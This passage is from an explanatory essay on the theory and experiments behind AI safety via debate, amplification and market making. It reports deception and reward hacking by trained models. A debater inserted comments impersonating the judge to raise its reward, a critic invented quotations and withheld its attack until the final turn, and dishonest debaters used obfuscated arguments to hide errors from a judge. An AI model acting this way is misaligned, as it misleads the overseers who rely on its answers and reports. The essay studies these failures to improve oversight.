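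At first, market making seemed to reach only NP. A commenter asked how it could add N numbers for a judge who can add only two at a time. Debate needs only about log N rounds because each round halves the list, as in the prime-counting example. Adv has no opponent to check its claims about the halves, so it would have to show H every addition.

Hubinger's solution was to let Adv quote M's predictions on other questions. For example, suppose M has to predict the sum of the list 3, 5, 2, 7. H accepts an argument about several numbers only if it adds up M's predictions for the two halves, and an argument about one number only if it shows the number. If M predicts 8 and 9 for the halves but 18 for the whole list, Adv can point out that 8 + 9 = 17. If M instead predicts 10 for the second half, 18 is consistent with its predictions for the halves, but when the question is the sum of 2 and 7, Adv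 can show that M's predictions for the single numbers add up to 9. Adv can attack every set of predictions except the correct one, and once M has learned that set, it gives the right total immediately.

The EXP proof applies this rule to the entries of the Turing machine's table. H listens only to arguments that derive an entry from M's predictions about the previous step, which leaves only one stable set of predictions. For the original question, Adv finds the time the machine stops and presents it to H. HCH has no Adv to find this time, so the proof for HCH asks about the latest time the machine could stop.

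The same commenter objected that arguments could go in circles. Adv might defend "8 − 5 = 2" by citing M's prediction that 2 + 5 = 8, then defend that prediction by citing 8 − 5 = 2. Hubinger replied that H can in principle insist on simpler subquestions for any computable claim. The commenter doubted that people could do this in practice, since it is often unclear which cases are simpler.

Another objection was that training might never settle, because Adv earns nothing once M is always right. Suppose many coins have landed, and H estimates the number of heads by counting the heads among the coins Adv has shown and assuming that half of the rest are heads. If Adv always shows every coin, M can predict the true number at once. But if Adv shows coins at random and sometimes shows none, H's final estimate keeps varying and M can't predict it exactly, so Adv keeps earning rewards. Hubinger answered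 that Adv should be myopic, meaning it should choose the best argument against M's current prediction without considering how its habits affect what M has learned. He proposed training methods to encourage this but said it was unknown whether they would work. His complexity proofs avoid this problem because H ignores all but the permitted arguments and Adv gains nothing by varying them.

### Pointers, R and RE

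In strong HCH, messages may contain pointers to texts of any size, and those texts may contain further pointers. H can then store the tape as a linked list of notes, each holding one symbol and pointers to its neighbours. H carries out one step by reading and changing a few notes around the head, however long the tape is. Hubinger's first strategy now works for every machine that always halts, so strong HCH accesses R.

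Market making with pointers reaches R in much the same way. H considers two kinds of argument from Adv. One shows that the machine halts at its next step with a certain verdict, and the other shows that the next step leads to a new state and tape for which M predicts a certain verdict. H can check a single step, and a machine that halts has only finitely many steps. M must therefore be right about the last step, then the one before, and so on back to the first.

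These proofs count following a pointer as one easy step. But a pointer of b bits can distinguish at most 2ᵇ texts, and some problems in R require tapes far longer than any exponential. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute objects that such pointers need an unbounded number of bits to write down, so nobody could show one to H directly. Real computers also lack the unlimited memory that the pointers would refer to.

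The team's own comparison lists RE instead of R for a version of debate with pointers. RE contains the problems whose "yes" answers some program can confirm in finite time. The halting problem is outside R but in RE, because running a program that halts eventually confirms that it halts. The team chose RE to match a 2020 theorem about interactive proofs, which shows that two provers who share quantum entanglement can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any correct "yes" answer to a problem in RE.

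HCH cannot use Hubinger's strategy on the halting problem. If a machine never stops, the chain of questions never ends, and M could give the same answer, "accept" or "reject", to every question with zero loss. In the debate with pointers, Alice claims that the machine stops and commits to a complete table of its run, like the one above but of any finite size. Bob points to an entry that does not follow from the step before. If the machine never stops, every table Alice can offer contains such an entry, so Bob wins.

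Hubinger's market-making proof can be extended in the same way. H answers "no" unless Adv points to a time at which, according to M, the machine has stopped. If there is no such time, Adv has no argument to make, so "no" is stable. Market making with pointers therefore also accesses RE, but an optimal M would have to solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

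## What the results say about real judges and limited machines

Even for problems in EXP, an optimal M may need exponential time, so nobody could run it on large inputs. In the comments on Hubinger's post, one reader turned this into an argument against relying on the proofs:

1. Nobody can build a physical machine that solves problems outside P.
2. At the optimum, debate, HCH, market making and recursive reward modeling would produce models that solve problems outside P.
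3. The arguments for the safety of these proposals are about models at the optimum.

If so, the safety arguments don't cover any model anyone can build. This conclusion assumes that P and PSPACE are different. Proposals that reach EXP don't need that assumption, because the time hierarchy theorem proves that P and EXP are different.

Another commenter replied that P only stands in for what people can do alone. On that reading, the first premise claims that nobody can build a machine that solves problems people can't, which is much less plausible. The first commenter insisted that the post means P literally. But then people can solve everything in P and machines can solve nothing outside it, so AI could never do better than people. The second commenter thought one of those two assumptions had to be dropped.

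Another difficulty with the literal reading is that complexity classes describe how the resources a problem needs grow with its size, whereas a person has a fixed amount of time and attention. A person can solve a satisfiability problem with fewer than ten clauses, although the general problem is among the hardest in NP, but can't multiply a trillion numbers by hand, although multiplication is in P. A problem is also in P as long as a polynomial-time algorithm for it exists, even if nobody knows the algorithm. One commenter imagined an AI that estimates the efficiency of a wind turbine by inventing a new way to solve the equations. That problem was already in P, but people hadn't written the program. AI systems could therefore far exceed their supervisors' abilities while solving only problems in P.

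Hubinger accepted that the proofs are something like analogies, which help to show how powerful the proposals are in theory. He agreed that results about the optimum don't necessarily carry over to real models, but he thought this meant that someone has to find guarantees that hold away from the optimum, not that it was bad news for the proposals. The commenter who had defended the analogy compared the proofs to convergence proofs in reinforcement learning, whose assumptions fail in practice. The commenter argued that an algorithm adapted from one with such a proof still deserves more trust than one that never had a proof.

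The same commenter found the new proofs less convincing than the original one for debate. In debate, H follows a disagreement down to a point small enough to check, which is also why one might expect honesty to win in practice. The proofs for amplification and market making simulate Turing machines with questions such as what is in cell 3 at time 2, and nobody expects people to use an AI assistant that way.

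### Flaws that neither debater can find

Experiments with people showed that when debaters have limited computing power, a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano reported this in *Debate update* in December 2020 and called such an argument an obfuscated argument.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. Bob can run a fast test that shows she is wrong, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no published method can find them in a feasible time. A number that is not prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so Alice divides the range up to the square root in two and claims that neither half contains a factor. One of these claims is false. Bob would know which if he had unlimited computing power, but he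 doesn't. If he could always tell, he could keep halving the range until he had factored the number. If he guesses, he has to be right about a thousand times in a row to find the factor.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example would cause trouble in a real debate, because Bob might convince the judge that factoring is hard and that his failure to find a factor is no evidence for Alice. They were more worried about physics questions like the iceberg problem, and they could construct obfuscated arguments for every one they studied. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, then argues that the subclaim holds and supports the answer. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

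Suppose such an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them wrong. Twenty random checks have a 2% chance of finding the error, and otherwise the judge sees only correct steps, as in an honest argument. Length doesn't reliably distinguish the two either. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for comparison, they had about 30 steps before they were half finished.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, one can trust only their answers to problems in MA, a version of NP whose checker may toss coins and occasionally make a mistake. Many complexity theorists suspect that MA and NP are the same class. If so, debate between limited machines would reach only NP, which a judge can reach by checking a single answer, instead of PSPACE or NEXP. Barnes and Christiano expect amplification to have the same problem.

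### Checking one step of a long argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) works within this limit and studies how little human judgement is enough. Suppose a task takes T steps, each either a small calculation or a question for a person. Alice carries out the task and writes down every step, predicting a person's answer to each question. Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

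If people's answers are consistent, a debate can check a computation that needs T human judgements using only a constant number of them, however large T is. The honest debater takes about T log T steps, or roughly 20 million when T is a million, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Obfuscation doesn't work here because the honest debater can redo every step.

Real people disagree, so a second theorem treats each judgement as a random draw. In one example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and estimates that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in one of them. If Bob disputes this, human raters look at that study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to her estimate.

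Errors too small for the raters to detect could still add up over T steps. The theorem therefore requires that shifting the probability of every human answer by at most ε shifts the probability of the final answer by less than Kε, for some number K. The number of human answers needed then depends on K² instead of T. Even when K = 1, the published protocol needs about 20 million answers about the disputed step. Better constants may be possible, but with these the method saves nothing on a task with fewer than 20 million judgements. The objection that complexity only describes growth applies here too.

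Both theorems still assume that a patient enough person could check the entire argument, and that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately. They also use human judgement as the standard of correctness, so they don't guarantee correct answers to questions that people reliably get wrong.

### Probabilities in place of a flaw

Writing out the whole argument is expensive. A model that writes software would have to document every piece of the code in advance, in case Bob objected to it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, go back to following a single branch of the argument, but they no longer ask Bob to find the flaw:

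1. Alice, the prover, divides the question into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this for the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

Bob's probability for a claim should match what his probabilities for its parts imply and, in the last round, what the person decides. Alice earns points if a mismatch is in the direction she predicted and loses points if she gets the direction wrong.

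Suppose Alice divides the range in the factoring example into ten parts and claims that none contains a factor. Bob gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a true claim, and Bob's estimate will be off by only ten percentage points. If she divides that part in the same way, the error falls to about one point. Her reward is therefore small. In the older debate, Bob would have had to guess which part contained the factor, and he would have been wrong nine times out of ten.

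The theorem shows that for every strategy Alice might use, some Bob with moderately more computing power keeps her from profiting by wrong answers. How much more depends on q, the number of subclaims per round, because the bound contains a factor of 2³ᑫ, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also doesn't provide a way to train this Bob, since the procedure that constructs him requires the correct answers.

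But Bob can also defeat some honest arguments. Suppose a proof has 300 steps, all correct. Bob could give each step a 1/300 chance of being wrong and claim that no two errors would ever occur together. His estimates then imply that the proof certainly contains an error, although each is off by only a third of a percentage point. But suppose 200 out of 300 studies find that a drug works. To remove the majority, Bob has to overturn 50 of the 200, so he must give the average supporting study a 1/4 chance of being wrong. That error is much larger, and Alice can expose it.

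Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of its subclaims change the probability of its conclusion by at most ρε. ρ is 4 for the studies and 300 for the proof. An honest Alice can win if she has a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim. If she has only unstable arguments, she may lose even though she is right, but instability doesn't help a dishonest Alice. The June 2025 preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects this by using the probability of each subclaim separately.

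Stability also affects how long training takes. With ρ = 4 and ten rounds, the rewards noticeably favour honesty only after on the order of a million debates. If Bob chose at random among ten subclaims in each round, as he might in the older debate, it would take around ten billion. Because mathematical proofs tend to be unstable, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking them with software and using debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou tested a prover–estimator game by training language models on long reading tasks with known answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

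### How few bits a judge can read

In February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues returned to unlimited debaters in *Debate is efficient with your time*. They count only the bits the judge reads, however long the debate is. Suppose the debate is about the output of a circuit with a million gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes 20 bits because 2²⁰ is just over a million, and three more bits for its output and two inputs, for a total of 23. A circuit with s gates needs at most log₂ s + 3 bits.

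The same trick works on the judge of an ordinary debate, because that judge is a polynomial-time algorithm. Alice can write out its computation after the debate, and Bob can point to a faulty step. A judge who reads O(log n) bits, where n is the length of the input, can therefore decide everything in PSPACE. In fact, such judges can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly.

The "/poly" means that the algorithm receives advice, a string of polynomial length that depends only on the length of the input. The class includes advice because the definition allows a different judge for each input length, even if no single program could produce them all. A judge who reads only O(log n) bits can be described by a polynomial-size table that lists which bit to read next and when to accept, and this table can serve as the advice. Advice can be unrealistically powerful. If the answer to a problem depends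 only on the length of the input, one bit of advice is enough to solve it, even if no program could compute that bit.

For a million-bit input, the judge must read at least around 20 bits if the answer depends on every bit of the input, and harder problems can take more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that around 20 are enough whatever the complexity of the problem, but if the judge of the original debate is a circuit with n³ gates, for example, the bound is 63. Even 63 bits is very little to read, but the debaters may need exponential time for problems like these. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much a judge must read when the debaters are limited.

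### What debaters learn in training

None of these theorems shows that training will find the honest strategy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gave the first evidence that training debaters against themselves makes judges more accurate. But the researchers assigned the debaters their sides, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to choose the right answer.

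Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested the method on competition mathematics. One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, learned to play both Alice, who solves a problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

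Without Bob, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while Alice's reward kept rising. She had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and 30% of the way through training, such comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on the correct answers.

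Bob played far from optimally. In early experiments without a word limit, he wrote long criticisms that won almost every debate. A 150-word limit prevented this, but he still rarely admitted that Alice was right, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. He invented quotations from her solutions when the judge was weakened. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, but he improved only slowly, although he could learn to tell which solutions were correct.

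In the shorter of two accounts titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. Developers would keep only Alice's first answer, so Bob may lie as long as the pressure he puts on Alice improves that answer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton concede that a word limit could also keep Bob from explaining a subtle mistake. Their argument is reasonable for a training method, but it gives up the theoretical property that Bob cannot win when Alice is right.

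A concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues shows that a debater's solutions can improve while the judge gets worse at recognizing correct ones. They trained Qwen3-30B on the harder questions from a set of competition problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. Alice's accuracy rose to between that of a model trained without a critic and that of one trained on the correct answers. But after about 50 training steps, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In the four-turn version, Bob, the critic, learned to agree with Alice at first and then attack her in his final statement, when she could no longer reply. These results come from a single run of each method. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the model could already solve most of the problems, and think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens.

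It is also unclear whether Bob needs to be trained at all. Kenton and colleagues found that a fixed critic did no better than no critic. But they also cite Gould and colleagues, who simulated training by generating many answers and selecting the best. In that work, a critic helped, but optimising it added little. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) adds a theoretical reason for doubt by proving that making the two debaters opponents can be worse for learning than having them cooperate. It also shows that a little noise in the judge's feedback can reduce accuracy disproportionately.

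Much therefore depends on the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that weak judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser, but only above a certain level of capability. Their judges were language models, as were those in the two mathematics experiments. With human judges, rhetoric is an additional concern. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) studies whether rhetorical strategies give one side an advantage when the correct answer is known. In the proofs, H always recognises a flaw once it is exposed, but the paper points out that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it.
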